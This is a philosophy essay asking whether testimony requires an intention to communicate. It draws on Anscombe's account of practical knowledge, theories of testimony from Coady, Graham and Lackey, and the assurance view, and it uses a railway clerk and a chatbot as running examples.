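# Does testimony require an intention to communicate? Anscombe, Grice and artificial speakers

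## Testimony, telling and intending

In philosophy, testimony includes almost any case in which someone conveys information in speech or writing and another person may come to know something from it. Examples are a friend's account of last night's match, a stranger's directions to a hotel, and a report by a United Nations commission. Courts use the word more narrowly, for evidence that a witness gives under oath. Elizabeth Fricker's definition, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, does not restrict the subject matter or require the speaker to be well placed to know about it. According to Gelfert's *Testimony* (2018), philosophers of opposed schools agree that testimony may be the only way to get knowledge as deep and broad as people usually think they have.

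Accounts differ on what else testimony needs. Many philosophers say the speaker must also intend to communicate something, and this has become harder to take for granted now that people get information from computer programs that write. Elizabeth Anscombe and Paul Grice matter most to the question of what such an intention would involve. Anscombe (1919–2001) published her short book *Intention* in 1957. Grice (1913–1988) taught mainly at Oxford until 1967 and then at Berkeley, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* (2005). They disagreed about how a person knows what she is doing or is going to do.

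### A cancelled train

Here is a clear case of testimony. Mara is a clerk at a railway station. Ned comes to her window shortly after nine and asks about his train. Mara has just read a message from the control room and tells him, "The 9:15 is cancelled." Ned believes her and goes to find a bus. The train really is cancelled, and Ned had nothing else to go on.

Ned could form the same belief from the same true sentence even if it came from a different source. Suppose Mara says it while asleep at her desk, dreaming of some other 9:15, and Ned, who cannot see her behind the blind, thinks she is answering his question. Or suppose nobody is at the window and a loudspeaker plays a recording. Mara recorded the words last spring, along with several hundred others, and a computer plays them whenever the control room removes the train from the timetable. She had no particular morning in mind when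 she recorded them, and this morning she is at home. Or suppose Ned types his question into the railway's website, and a chatbot replies with the same four words.

Ned ends up with the same true belief each time, but it would be odd to say that Mara told him about his train while she was asleep. The recording is a less clear case, because the railway's staff installed the loudspeaker to inform passengers of cancellations, and a person once spoke the words. Nobody composed the chatbot's sentence or read it before Ned did.

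### Uttering, saying, telling and convincing

When Mara speaks in her sleep, she utters the sentence, and its words have their usual English meaning. But she does not say that the 9:15 is cancelled, in the philosophical sense of asserting it, because she does not put it forward as true. Awake, she could say it without telling Ned. She might mutter it while copying the message into the station log, or say it to a driver on the telephone while Ned listens at the window. Ned could learn as much from overhearing that call as from an answer to his question, but Mara would be telling the driver, not him.

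To tell someone something is to address a statement to her so that she may take the speaker's word for it. In *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, Hinchman argues that telling differs from mere assertion in the kind of reason it gives. On his account, when Mara tells Ned about the train, she invites his trust and intends him to gain a reason for belief simply by understanding what she is doing, without having to treat her words as evidence. Hinchman starts from J. L. Austin's comparison between testifying and promising. Someone who has received a promise may rely on it and make promises of her own based on it. Moran, in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, gives more weight to responsibility. A speaker who openly tells somebody something takes responsibility for its truth, and by doing so she makes her utterance a reason to believe it. Philosophers call this the assurance view. On this view, if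 Ned merely overhears the telephone call, he may have excellent evidence that his train is not coming, but he has no assurance from Mara.

Anscombe wrote about the hearer's side of the exchange. She distinguished believing a person from believing what the person says, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* describes two kinds of case in which a hearer believes what is said without believing the speaker. Ned may have already seen the cancellation on his phone, in which case he believes what Mara says without relying on her. Or he may think that Mara has misread the board and, in trying to deceive him, has told him the truth. Anscombe thought that the question of whether Ned believes Mara arises only if he notices the sounds, takes them as an attempt to communicate, realises that they are meant for him, understands them correctly and knows who is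 producing them. The Ned outside the blind wrongly takes a sleeper's mumbling for an attempt to communicate. It is much harder to say whether the Ned who reads the chatbot's reply makes the same mistake.

Convincing is different again, because it depends on what the hearer comes to believe. Ned may remember that Mara sent him to the wrong platform last week, and not believe her. She has still told him, and she may resent his disbelief; Anscombe thought that not being believed is an insult and can be an injury. Mara could also convince Ned without telling him anything, by turning her screen so that he can read the control room's message himself. So Ned's conviction cannot show that anyone told him about the train, whether the words came from a sleeper or a chatbot, or that he was right to be convinced. Philosophers disagree about whether a hearer needs positive grounds for thinking a speaker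 reliable, or may believe her as long as he has no reason for doubt.

Philosophers disagree about how testimony relates to saying and telling. Some identify it with saying that something is so, and others with telling. Jennifer Lackey distinguishes speaker testimony, which depends on what the speaker intends, from hearer testimony, which depends on what a hearer may reasonably take from the act.

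### Three uses of "intention"

Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) introduces its subject through three uses of the word "intention", and Mara's morning includes examples of all three. When Mara reads the control room's message, she says to a colleague, "I'm going to tell the man at the window." She is expressing an intention for the future. A minute later she is telling Ned, and doing so intentionally, as she would not be if she were talking in her sleep. She also tells him with a further intention, to get him to the bus before it leaves. One kind can occur without the others. If the telephone rang before she reached the window, she might intend to tell Ned but never do it. Or she might tell him intentionally with no further aim, since Anscombe allowed that a person can act intentionally for no particular reason.

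Moran and Stone (2017), in *Anscombe on the Expression of Intention*, point out that Anscombe's first heading is the expression of an intention, as when someone says that she is going for a walk, whereas most later writers begin with having an intention. The same grammar is also used for predictions. A student who says "I am going to fail this exam", an example from *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, is normally making a prediction. Anscombe looked for the difference in how a speaker would justify what she says. If asked why she is going to tell Ned, Mara would give a reason for telling him, whereas the student would give evidence that she will fail. A chatbot can write "I'm going to check the timetable" as fluently as Mara can say it, but the words alone do not settle whether they express an intention.

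One act has many true descriptions. In Anscombe's example, a man at a pump is moving his arm up and down, pumping water and replenishing a house's water supply. He may also be casting a funny shadow on the rock behind him without meaning to. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* describes an action as intentional only "under a description". Repeatedly asking "Why are you doing that?" brings out the order among the descriptions under which the action is intentional. Mara moves her lips to speak, and she speaks to tell Ned about the train. If she also wakes the stationmaster's dog, she probably does not do that intentionally.

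So we have to specify which intention we are asking about. A language student who reads "The 9:15 is cancelled" aloud to practise her vowels speaks intentionally but communicates nothing. Philosophers usually mean a communicative intention, an idea that goes back to Grice. This is an intention to produce a response in a hearer partly by getting her to recognise that very intention.

Philosophers also disagree about which of the three uses explains the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), the majority treat intention as a state of mind, which a person can be in before she has done anything. Someone may intend to write a book review and not yet have opened the book. Followers of Anscombe resist this and begin from action that is already under way. To find an intention in a machine, the majority would look for a state inside it with the right role,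 while Anscombe's followers would first have to find something that the machine is doing, in the sense in which Mara is telling Ned about his train.

### Whether testimony needs an intention, and what an intention needs

Whether Mara had to intend anything for Ned to receive testimony is a separate question from what it takes for her to have that intention. Someone might hold that testimony always requires an intention but that having one takes little, so a chatbot might qualify. Someone else might think that intending takes more than any chatbot has, and still count a chatbot's reply to Ned as testimony, on the view that testimony requires no intention. Anyone who argues that chatbots cannot testify because they intend nothing must therefore defend both the claim that testimony requires an intention and the claim that chatbots have none.

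Anscombe and Grice disagreed about what it takes to have an intention. Anscombe held that a person who is doing something intentionally knows that she is doing it, and knows this without observing herself or inferring it from evidence. She called this practical knowledge. Mara, for example, does not have to listen to her own voice to know that she is telling Ned about his train.

Grice held that a person may believe she will do something only if she already has sufficient evidence that she will. In his view, she infers what she will do from what she knows of her abilities and from the state of her own will, which does not include a belief that she will do it.

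The phrase "licensed wishful thinking" comes from Grice, who used it in 1971 to object to the view that deciding to do something is enough, without prior evidence, to entitle a person to believe that she will do it. Wishful thinkers believe things because they want them to be true. Grice complained that, if the view were right, deciding would be a permitted way of doing the same.

### How a chatbot comes to write the sentence

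The chatbot on the railway's website runs on a language model, a neural network that produces text one piece at a time. The railway may well have taken the model from another company, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives as a typical arrangement. A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units, and training adjusts the numbers that set the strengths of the connections. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer runs the network on an enormous body of text and has it predict each next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. GPT-4's software, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". The first predictions are no better than chance, but after each one the training procedure shifts the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and after billions of these steps the network can continue almost any text fluently. Nothing built into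 the network yet favours true or useful text, as Millière and Buckner (2024) observe in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, so developers train it further. In one common method, people rank alternative replies, a second model learns to score replies as those people would, and the developer adjusts the network towards replies that score well. When Ned types his question, the software converts it into tokens, along with the railway's instructions and perhaps the control room's latest message. The network then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software selects one, often by a weighted random draw. The software adds that token to the end of the sequence and feeds the whole sequence back in to get the next. If the sequence includes the control room's message, then after "The 9:15 is" most of the probability should go to "cancelled", though a little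 will go to "delayed" and to thousands of other continuations. Many recent models also use this loop to write out intermediate reasoning steps before the answer.

Arguing from this description alone that the chatbot cannot intend to tell Ned anything commits what Millière and Buckner call the Redescription Fallacy. A low-level description of a system rules out a capacity only if there is also evidence that nothing fitting the description could have it. A piano produces harmony although it is a set of hammers striking strings, and Mara tells people about trains although her brain is a mass of firing neurons. Their point doesn't support the conclusion that the chatbot can intend to tell Ned something, either. They think that debates of this kind depend at least partly on how trained models behave and on what goes on inside them, which we cannot work out from the training method. The intention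 might also belong to somebody at the railway, who put the chatbot on the website so that passengers could find out about their trains. Somebody once put up the loudspeaker for much the same reason, although the person who set up the chatbot never chose the words that Ned read.

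## Does giving testimony require an intention?

Most philosophers who write about testimony have human speakers in mind, and most of them assume that nobody testifies without intending to. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces this assumption through the literature and uses Duncan Pritchard's phrase "the intentional transfer of a belief from one agent to another" to express the common view. Mara's answer to Ned fits this description well. But Pritchard was describing the paradigm case, and people also learn things from diaries, overheard remarks and speakers who didn't notice they were listening.

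### Coady's definition and Graham's revision

Later writers usually start from C. A. J. Coady's *Testimony: A Philosophical Study* (1992). For Coady, a speaker testifies that something is so, by stating it, if and only if:

- her stating it is evidence that it is so, and she offers it as evidence;
- she has the relevant competence, authority or credentials to state it truly;
- her statement is relevant to some disputed or unresolved question, and she directs it to people who need evidence on the matter.

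Offering and directing are intentional acts, so the first and third clauses of the definition require an intention. The rest of the definition depends on facts the speaker may not know, such as whether her word is good evidence and whether anyone needs to be told.

Peter Graham argued in 1997 that a speaker can testify without these facts being in place. As Graham, in *Testimony as Speech Act, Testimony as Source*, retells the argument, she may be unreliable, and her hearers may know it. She may lack the competence she claims, or be out to deceive. The question may already be closed, with nobody in need of evidence. A perjurer, after all, does testify. Graham's replacement says that a speaker testifies by making a statement if and only if:

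- she offers her statement as evidence that it is so;
- she intends her audience to believe that she has the relevant competence, authority or credentials;
- she believes that her statement is relevant to a question she takes to be disputed or unresolved, and directs it at people she takes to need evidence.

Graham turns Coady's factual conditions into conditions on the speaker's state of mind. The new definition counts liars and fools as testifying, but it requires more intention than Coady's did, and the second clause may require too much. Suppose Mara says, "Don't go by me, I only started on Monday, but the 9:15 is cancelled." She is not trying to make Ned think she is an authority, but if the train leaves on time without him, he will still say that she told him it was cancelled.

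Both definitions draw on legal testimony. Mößner (2011), in *The Concept of Testimony*, reports the suspicion that Coady unconsciously applied the strict requirements of legal testimony to everyday talk. Graham came to think that his own 1997 clauses capture only one sense of "testify", which is to confirm something on especially good grounds, as people do when they certify or vouch for it. In another sense, to testify is to inform, which means intending the hearer to form a new belief. Philosophers also use "testimony" more broadly, for any speech act that expresses a belief. But Graham follows the linguists' account, on which a speaker expresses a belief by intending her hearer to take the utterance as a reason to think she has that belief. So even testimony in this broadest sense involves an intention directed at a hearer.

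### The diary, the soliloquy and the passenger who does not understand

Suppose that Ida, who had Mara's job in the 1950s, kept a diary in a locked drawer and did not intend anyone else to read it. After her death, her nephew reads in it that the station flooded on 3 February 1953. He believes the entry, which is true. Ida did not offer it to anyone as evidence or direct it to anyone who needed evidence, so she did not testify by Coady's definition or Graham's. Yet her nephew has learned about the flood from what she wrote, by understanding it and taking her to be honest and well placed to know. Historians rely on private papers in the same way.

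Jennifer Lackey thinks that such cases have divided philosophers because the concept of testimony has two sides. In *The nature of testimony*, she argues that earlier accounts either ran the two together or left one of them out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the pair of definitions from her 2008 book, *Learning from Words*:

- *Speaker testimony*: in performing an act of communication, the speaker reasonably intends to convey the information that p, at least partly in virtue of the act's communicable content.
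- *Hearer testimony*: the speaker makes an act of communication, and her hearer reasonably takes it as conveying the information that p, at least partly in virtue of its communicable content.

On Lackey's view, a speaker who meets either definition has testified. The clause about content excludes cases in which someone learns from the sound of an utterance rather than its meaning. In an example from *Testimonial knowledge*, a woman sings "I have a soprano voice" in a soprano voice. A listener who believes her because of how she sounds has perceptual knowledge. The word "reasonably" excludes private codes, so Mara cannot testify to a cancellation by humming a tune that only she associates with cancelled trains.

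The diary is hearer testimony without speaker testimony, and so is an overheard soliloquy. Alone in the locked office, Mara reads the morning's messages and says aloud to herself, "Bridge down at Alder. Nothing's going north today." Ned hears her through the wall. She is sincere, but she is not talking to anyone. Speaker testimony can also occur without hearer testimony. A man comes to the window, and Mara tells him clearly that his train is cancelled. Most of her passengers speak English, so she expects him to understand, but he speaks only Portuguese and goes to wait on the platform. She reasonably intended to inform him, which is enough for speaker testimony, but he has learned nothing from what she said. Mößner adds the case of a hearer who understands the statement but doesn't accept it because he thinks the speaker is insincere or incompetent.

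In her book, Lackey says that an act of communication requires the speaker to intend to express some communicable content, but not to intend to communicate it to anyone. Hearer testimony therefore requires an intention to express something, but not an intention to communicate it. Ida meets this requirement because she meant to put the flood into words, and Mara meets it in her locked office. If an act of communication had to be an attempt to reach somebody, Ida's diary would not qualify, and the second definition would lose its best example. If anything that a hearer reasonably mistakes for communication were enough, Mara would be testifying even when she talked in her sleep.

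Mößner still thinks the account is too broad. She discusses Lackey's example of someone who asks a friend whether there is any cake in the kitchen and sees him nod. The friend did not hear the question and is nodding to music on earphones that the questioner cannot see. The requirement that the speaker intend to express something excludes this case, since the friend meant nothing by his nod. But the questioner cannot tell that he has not testified, so whether he has testified still depends on a fact about him. Mößner also objects that congratulations and thanks are communication but not testimony. That objection is weaker, because a passenger who hears the stationmaster congratulate Mara on her new job learns that she has one.

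Graham (2022), in *Testimony is not disjunctive*, denies that one concept covers both halves of Lackey's account. He argues that "testimony" has several meanings, some of which name speech acts, while another names the process by which people form beliefs from what others assert. Ida's diary gives some support for separating these meanings. If she testified because her nephew read the entry reasonably, then something he did made her a testifier years after her death. That is an odd thing to say, though we can naturally say that he relied on her word.

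### What the hearer can know without it

Graham's own examples involve less intention than the diary does. Colleen, practising her rusty English, says "John is hilarious" within earshot of Agnieszka, who takes it as a remark to her and believes it. In a second version, Colleen utters the words in a spasm. In a third case, lightning sets driftwood alight in the pattern "S.O.S.", and a pilot concludes that someone on the island needs help. In Graham's view, nobody has testified in these cases, but Agnieszka and the pilot go through the same mental process as they would if somebody had.

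Graham argues that such beliefs can still be justified. Many philosophers think that even an illusory visual experience can justify a belief, and others think that visual experience justifies beliefs because vision is reliable in normal conditions. Either account applies to understanding speech, which is reliable in normal conditions too. Graham leaves open whether such beliefs can amount to knowledge, which seems less likely. When Ned hears Mara talking in her sleep, he may be justified in believing that his train is cancelled, and it is. But she was dreaming of a different 9:15, so his belief is true only by luck.

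The soliloquy involves no such luck. Mara says that nothing is going north because she has read a message that the bridge is down, and she would have said something different if the message had been different. A communicative intention is therefore not the only way to tie words to facts. The speaker's own belief doesn't seem essential either. In one of Lackey's examples, a creationist teacher, Stella, tells her pupils what the textbooks say about human evolution without believing it. Lackey argues that the pupils can come to know it even though Stella does not.

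### Giving someone an assurance

Intention has a larger role in the assurance view. Anscombe anticipated this view in "What Is It to Believe Someone?" (1979), where she describes believing someone, in a particular case, as trusting him for the truth. She contrasts an interpreter with a teacher. An interpreter who faithfully translates a falsehood has made no mistake, and a listener who accepts it believes the original speaker. A teacher who repeats a falsehood is wrong, even if she is not an original authority on the subject, and her pupils believe or disbelieve the teacher herself.

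In *Getting Told and Being Believed*, Moran treats believing the speaker as central to testimony. He develops Angus Ross's suggestion that telling provides a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. One of his arguments compares telling with planting evidence. A glove at the scene of a burglary is evidence against its owner until the detective learns that someone left it there to make him suspect her. Mara also produces her sentence to make Ned believe something, and he knows it. If her words were like the glove, this knowledge should make him suspicious. Ordinarily it makes him more willing to believe her, which Moran explains by saying that she has openly made herself responsible for the truth of what she says.

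Only a free and deliberate act can do this. A drug that made Mara blurt out whatever she believed might make her words better evidence, since she could no longer lie, but she would not be giving Ned her word. Supporters of the view also conclude that an assurance is not evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their reasoning with a fingerprint, which is evidence that someone was in the shop whether or not she wanted to leave it. An assurance counts in favour of a belief only because the speaker intended it to, and nobody can give one by accident. The step from this to their conclusion is open to doubt, because nobody signs a contract by accident either, yet a signature is good evidence of what the signatory agreed to.

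On Hinchman's definition, a speaker tells a hearer that p if and only if the hearer recognises that, in asserting that p, the speaker intends him to gain access to a reason to believe that p, to recognise this intention, and to gain access to the reason as a direct result of recognising it. By this standard, Mara never told the Portuguese passenger anything. Hinchman argues in *Telling as Inviting to Trust* that when these conditions hold, a speaker who misleads her hearer is responsible for his error epistemically as well as causally.

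Critics reply that the definition demands too much of small children. It requires thoughts about other people's thoughts about one's own thoughts. According to the developmental research summarised in the encyclopedia, most children cannot manage these until they are about five or six, yet three-year-olds already learn from their parents. A defender could say that children grasp the speaker's intention in some less explicit way, much as Graham asks readers to take a generous view of the "inference" involved in understanding speech. The defender would then have to explain what that grasp consists of.

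Lackey's eavesdropper case raises a different difficulty. A friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears without either of you noticing her. She knows as much about the friend as you do, is as good a judge of what people say and has no more reason for doubt. The friend has given an assurance only to you, yet your belief seems no better supported than hers.

A supporter of the assurance view might answer that Evelyn is relying on an assurance given to someone else, since she trusts the remark because she can tell that the friend was vouching for it to you. But this doesn't explain the soliloquy, where Mara was vouching for nothing to anybody and Ned still learned that the bridge was down. As the addressee, you can complain to your friend if the shop is shut, whereas Evelyn can only regret having listened. That difference is real, but it concerns what the friend owes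 each of you and does not show that you knew more than Evelyn.

### Insinuating a bribe

A speaker can also intend to convey something, succeed, and still not have testified to it, at least if testifying means making a commitment that others can hold the speaker to. Vesga (2023), in *Communicating Testimonial Commitment*, imagines a superintendent who says of a police commissioner, "I gave him a hundred thousand reasons to retire." He intends his audience to gather that he paid a bribe, and they do. If anyone later tries to hold him to that claim, he can reply that he never told them so.

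One explanation is that speakers testify only to the literal content of their words. Vesga attributes this view to Elizabeth Fricker and Sanford Goldberg. He sees its appeal, because a speaker can always deny a private intention while the meanings of words are public, but he thinks it excludes too much. For example, María and Gabriel are planning a barbecue and lack only charcoal. They have time for one trip, and when Gabriel offers to go, María tells him, "There is a store down the road." She has committed herself to the store's being open and selling charcoal, although she has said neither. If the store is shut, she can excuse herself by saying that she thought it was open, but not by saying that she never told him it was.

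Vesga explains the commitment by cooperation. Vesga calls a proposition cooperatively warranted when the best explanation of how someone's act serves a shared goal requires it to be true, given what is public to the people who share the goal. María's remark helps with the barbecue only if Gabriel can buy charcoal at the store. If the hosts were still arguing about whether to have a barbecue or an indoor party, the same remark would commit her to the claim that the store is open, but not to the claim that it sells charcoal. A hint that counts as testimony between old friends may not count when a suspect is talking to an adversary, because they cooperate less.

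So María can be answerable for something she never specifically intended to convey. She may not have thought about the store's stock. But her commitment depends on her taking part in a shared plan, which she does intentionally. If she had murmured the sentence in her sleep, she would not have been helping to plan the barbecue.

An intention of this general kind also helps explain testimony by groups. In 2002 the United Nations Population Commission published a report on population trends. The encyclopedia's discussion supposes that the report included a claim about North, Central and South America that no member believed until the report was published, because each had worked on a different part. No member could then have intended to convey that particular claim, but they could all have intended readers to rely on whatever the finished report said. Philosophers disagree about whether the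 testimony belongs to the commission itself or to individuals, such as a spokesman.

### The hearsay rule

Under Rule 801 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, in its 2011 wording, a person's oral or written assertion, or nonverbal conduct, is a "statement" only if the person intended it as an assertion. Hearsay is a statement in this sense, made outside the current trial or hearing, that a party offers to prove the truth of what it asserts. Courts exclude hearsay unless an exception applies.

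Suppose Ned and his employer go to court over why he missed a day's work. Ned would be offering hearsay if he repeated Mara's words to prove that the train was cancelled, but not if he testified that he saw her pull down the blind and go home at nine, because she did not mean to assert anything by leaving. The hearsay rule's drafters thought that people are less likely to fabricate when they are not trying to assert something. The rule requires an intention to assert, which need not be an intention to reach an audience. Ida could have asserted in her diary that the station flooded while hoping that nobody would read it.

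### Speakers who cannot help speaking

In *Language without communication intention*, a paper written in 1981, Galen Strawson (2018) describes people he calls the As, who have no intention to assert or to communicate. They don't even have the concept of intending to communicate. They think in something like eighteenth-century English, and from time to time they voice their thoughts involuntarily. Other As hear the sounds and, just as involuntarily, take them as sentences with the same meaning the speaker takes them to have. The sentences always express what the speaker believes, and the habit helps the As survive.

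Strawson argues that the As share a real language. He points out that understanding is involuntary for us too, since we cannot choose to hear a sentence in our own language as mere noise. He imagines a man with brain damage who has lost all grasp of what it is to communicate intentionally but still reads science textbooks and learns from them. Strawson also thinks it implausible that words would at once stop meaning anything to us if we all lost that grasp tomorrow. He allows that communicative intentions might be needed to explain how people acquire language, but he rejects the claim that nobody can explain what linguistic meaning is without them.

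The paper is about meaning, and whether the As could testify is a further question. Suppose one of them utters "There is a wolf by the river" and the others stay away from the river. If Strawson is right that the others understand the sentence, it is hard to deny that they could learn about the wolf from it. Because the As cannot lie, their words may even be better evidence than Mara's. But an A cannot give its word, and the others cannot believe the speaker in Anscombe's sense, which requires them to take the sounds as an attempt to communicate. The utterance does not meet Lackey's definition of speaker testimony, and it also fails her definition of hearer testimony if that requires an intention to express something. Even Graham's wider category, which covers Agnieszka and the pilot, seems to exclude the As, because hearers in that category reason from what they think the speaker wants them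 to believe.

It seems better to say that the As gain knowledge through language without testifying than to conclude that they do testify and that all these accounts are too narrow. An A that wrongly reported a wolf would be mistaken, but the others would have no more reason to reproach it than to reproach someone for sneezing.

### Knowledge, giving one's word and being answerable

The case for thinking that passing on knowledge requires a communicative intention is weak. Coady and Graham (1997) require one for the act of testifying, but neither definition implies that Ida's nephew learned nothing. Lackey counts what he learned as testimonial knowledge and requires only that Ida meant to express it. Supporters of the assurance view can agree that he knows about the flood, though they will say he knows it from evidence. According to Freiman, Fricker calls recorded station announcements "fake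 testimony", but even Fricker accepts that a passenger who discovers no one is speaking keeps his grounds for belief.

Giving one's word requires a demanding intention. For Moran and Hinchman, it must be a free act addressed to someone, and Hinchman adds that the hearer must recognise what the speaker is doing. Lackey's speaker testimony requires less, because a person can intend to convey information without inviting anyone to rely on her for it.

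Views differ most about what a speaker is answerable for and to whom. For Moran, she answers to the person she told for what she has freely vouched for. Goldberg has characterised testimony as speech in which the speaker represents herself as an authority on the truth of what she says. This would leave her open to criticism from anyone if she is not one. On Vesga's account, she must intend to take part in a cooperative exchange, but she may have to answer for things she never thought of conveying, as María does when Gabriel finds that the store has no charcoal.

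## Anscombe: knowing what one is saying without observation

If giving one's word is a free and deliberate act, as Moran and Hinchman think, then an account of telling needs an account of acting intentionally. Anscombe's *Intention* offers one based on a question that people can ask about an action, and on what the agent knows about what she is doing. Anscombe denied that what distinguishes intentional actions from other behaviour is some extra feature that accompanies them.

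### The question "Why?"

In *Intention*, Anscombe defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. She could not simply say that the question asks for a reason for acting, because she would then have had to explain what such a reason is. She also could not rely on the word "because", since an answer can contain it without giving a reason for acting. Someone who says "I knocked the cup off the table because I was startled" explains why she did something, but she had no reason for doing it. So Anscombe sorted through the answers people give, including those that reject the question.

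Suppose a colleague asks Mara why she is waking the stationmaster's dog. If she replies, "I didn't know I was," or says that she has only just noticed from the barking, she refuses the question, and she was not waking the dog intentionally. Anscombe also wanted to exclude involuntary movements, but she could not use the word "involuntary" without assuming what she had set out to explain, so she identified these movements by what a person can know about them. Someone who jerks as she falls asleep knows without observation that her body moved, but she can find out the cause only as anybody else would.

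Mara accepts the question if she gives a purpose ("So that he can catch the bus") or puts the act in a certain light ("Out of kindness"). She also accepts it if she mentions something in the past that makes the act a good or bad turn ("He lent me his umbrella on Monday"). She accepts it even if she answers "For no particular reason" or "I don't know why I did it". But Anscombe thought that if nobody ever had any answer except "For no particular reason", there would be no intentional action.

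Anscombe's idea of practical knowledge grows out of these refusals.

### From a bent knee to a yellow wall

Anscombe first illustrated knowledge without observation with the position of one's limbs. A person can normally say whether her knee is bent without looking. Anscombe then extended the idea to actions that reach beyond the body, such as painting a wall yellow or opening a window. The idea is harder to accept in these cases, because the painter, like anyone else in the room, seems to need to look to know that the wall is turning yellow.

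Anscombe rejected as "a mad account" the solution that the painter knows only what she intends, or perhaps how her arm is moving, and learns the rest by looking. Opening a window consists in making certain movements with a certain result, so to know that one is opening it is to know that one's movements are having that result. Özaltun (2016), in *Practical Knowledge of What Happens*, explains that if we separate what an agent knows she is doing from what happens, we also separate what she does from what happens, and can no longer distinguish opening the window from an accidental effect of her movements.

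Moran (2004), in *Anscombe on 'Practical Knowledge'*, thinks that the example of the limbs is a poor guide to the others. A person's awareness that her knee is bent does not help make it bent, whereas a painter's understanding of what she is doing helps make it true that she is painting the wall. Newstead (2009), in *Interpreting Anscombe's Intention §32ff*, adds that feedback from the muscles takes some 20 to 50 milliseconds to reach the brain, which is too late to explain how a teacher knows what she is going to write on the board before she starts. The feedback is also the wrong kind of information, because people know what they are doing under broad descriptions, and sometimes only under those. Someone who raises her arm knows that she is raising it, but could not say which muscles are contracting.

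Anscombe still gives observation a role in knowing what one is doing, which she compares to the role of the eyes in writing. In a passage Haddock quotes in *Knowledge Aided by Observation*, she calls observation "merely an aid" once the agent has some "knowledge or opinion" about the things she is dealing with. A painter, for example, has to see where the wall ends and have the right tin of paint.

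### The order of descriptions

An agent does not have this knowledge of her act under every true description. In Campbell's example in *An Epistemology for Practical Knowledge*, someone intentionally drinks her coffee and in doing so sloshes it out of the cup. She may know about the sloshing too, but only because she sees or feels it.

In Anscombe's full story of the man at the pump, the water is poisoned. If he means to kill the people in the house, Anscombe counts "poisoning the inhabitants" as a further description under which his one action is intentional. She also considered a man who knows about the poison but says that he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. He gives a reason for pumping but none for poisoning anyone, so by her criterion he does not poison them intentionally. Philosophers still disagree about this case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on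 intention counts a similar poisoning as intentional, even though the man neither intends nor wants it.

### The shopper and the detective

In Anscombe's example, a man goes round a town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists may be identical. Suppose both include "butter" but the man has bought margarine. The detective should correct his record, but it would be absurd for the shopper to correct his list in the same way, because his mistake was in what he bought. Anscombe borrows a phrase from the Greek philosopher Theophrastus to describe the shopper's mistake as "one of performance, not of judgement". In a shorter example, she imagines someone who says to himself "Now I press Button A" while pressing Button B. What he says is false, but the way to correct the mistake is to press Button A.

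Many writers have credited Anscombe with the idea that beliefs and desires have different "directions of fit", meaning that beliefs should fit the world and the world should fit desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Anscombe traces this attribution to John Searle in 1975 and rejects it, because she was describing two ways of knowing what the shopper buys, not comparing mental states. The detective can fail to know it by recording it wrongly, and the shopper can fail to know it by buying the wrong thing.

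### "I am a fool"

Anscombe models practical knowledge on a man who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing it or getting reports. She admitted that he would need a superhuman imagination to decide each next step, but if all goes well, he can say what the building is like. One might object that he knows only what it would be like if the workers obeyed him.

Anscombe replied with an example anyone can try. She wrote "I am a fool" on a blackboard with her eyes shut. She was writing those words, and she thought she could say so without adding "if my intention is getting executed".

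In *Intention*, Anscombe goes on to raise the thought that the writer's knowledge would have been the same even if the chalk had failed. Readers disagree about whether she endorses it. If she does, it is hard to see how practical knowledge could be knowledge of what happens. Özaltun attributes the thought to an imaginary opponent, one of many in the book, and concludes that a writer whose chalk has failed does not know what she has written, because she has written nothing. Özaltun also describes a rival reading, on which Anscombe endorses the thought, but only about a hitch in an action that is still under way. Özaltun's reading fits the rest of the book better, since Anscombe says elsewhere that she calls a statement like "I'm opening the window" knowledge precisely because it is true.

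### "The cause of what it understands"

Anscombe borrowed from Thomas Aquinas the formula that practical knowledge is "the cause of what it understands", whereas speculative knowledge, the ordinary kind, "is derived from the objects known". Campbell's knowledge that the pangolin is endangered depends on the fact that it is endangered, but the fact doesn't depend on Campbell's knowledge. Campbell cannot, however, drink coffee intentionally without knowing it, and in this sense the intentional action depends on the agent's knowledge.

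Campbell and Newstead both take "cause" here to mean a formal cause, which makes something the kind of thing it is, rather than an efficient cause, which brings it about. In *Deviant Formal Causation*, Paul (2011) gives the example of an arm going up. The movement could have been a stretch, a vote or a way of hailing a taxi, but it is a signal to go ahead with an assassination. The surroundings limit what the movement can be, since nobody can hail a taxi on a desert island, but when they would permit any of these acts, we have to look to the agent's own understanding of what he is doing. "The 9:15 is cancelled" could likewise be a vowel exercise, a line in a play or an answer to Ned. When Mara says it at the window, it is an answer partly because she understands it as one.

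Anscombe's followers see an advantage here over theories on which an action is intentional because an intention caused it. Paul retells Alfred Mele's story of a philosopher who intends to knock over his glass to distract his commentator. The intention upsets him so much that his hand shakes and knocks the glass over. His intention has caused what he intended, but by accident. Paul does not think this settles the matter, because an agent's thought and the resulting action can also fail to match in ways that Anscombe's followers find hard to account for.

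### Which of these does Mara know?

At the window, Mara makes sounds to say that the train is cancelled, says it to tell Ned, and tells him to convince him.

She would know she was making sounds even with her ears blocked, but she knows little about the sounds themselves. She could not say exactly where her tongue goes for the "n" in "nine", any more than someone raising an arm could list the muscles involved.

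She knows better than anyone that she is saying the train is cancelled. If Ned asks her to repeat herself, she does not have to remember what her voice sounded like. She could not know what she was saying if she had not learned English by listening to people, but she does not use what she learned as evidence of what she is saying. McGinn, in *Wittgenstein and Anscombe's Intention*, describes a similar case from Wittgenstein, who taught Anscombe. One man writes down 1, 5, 11, 19, 29, and another thinks of the formula n² + n − 1 and says, "Now I can go on." He has a right to say so because he has learned algebra and used such formulas before, although he does not offer his schooling as evidence that he will get the next number right.

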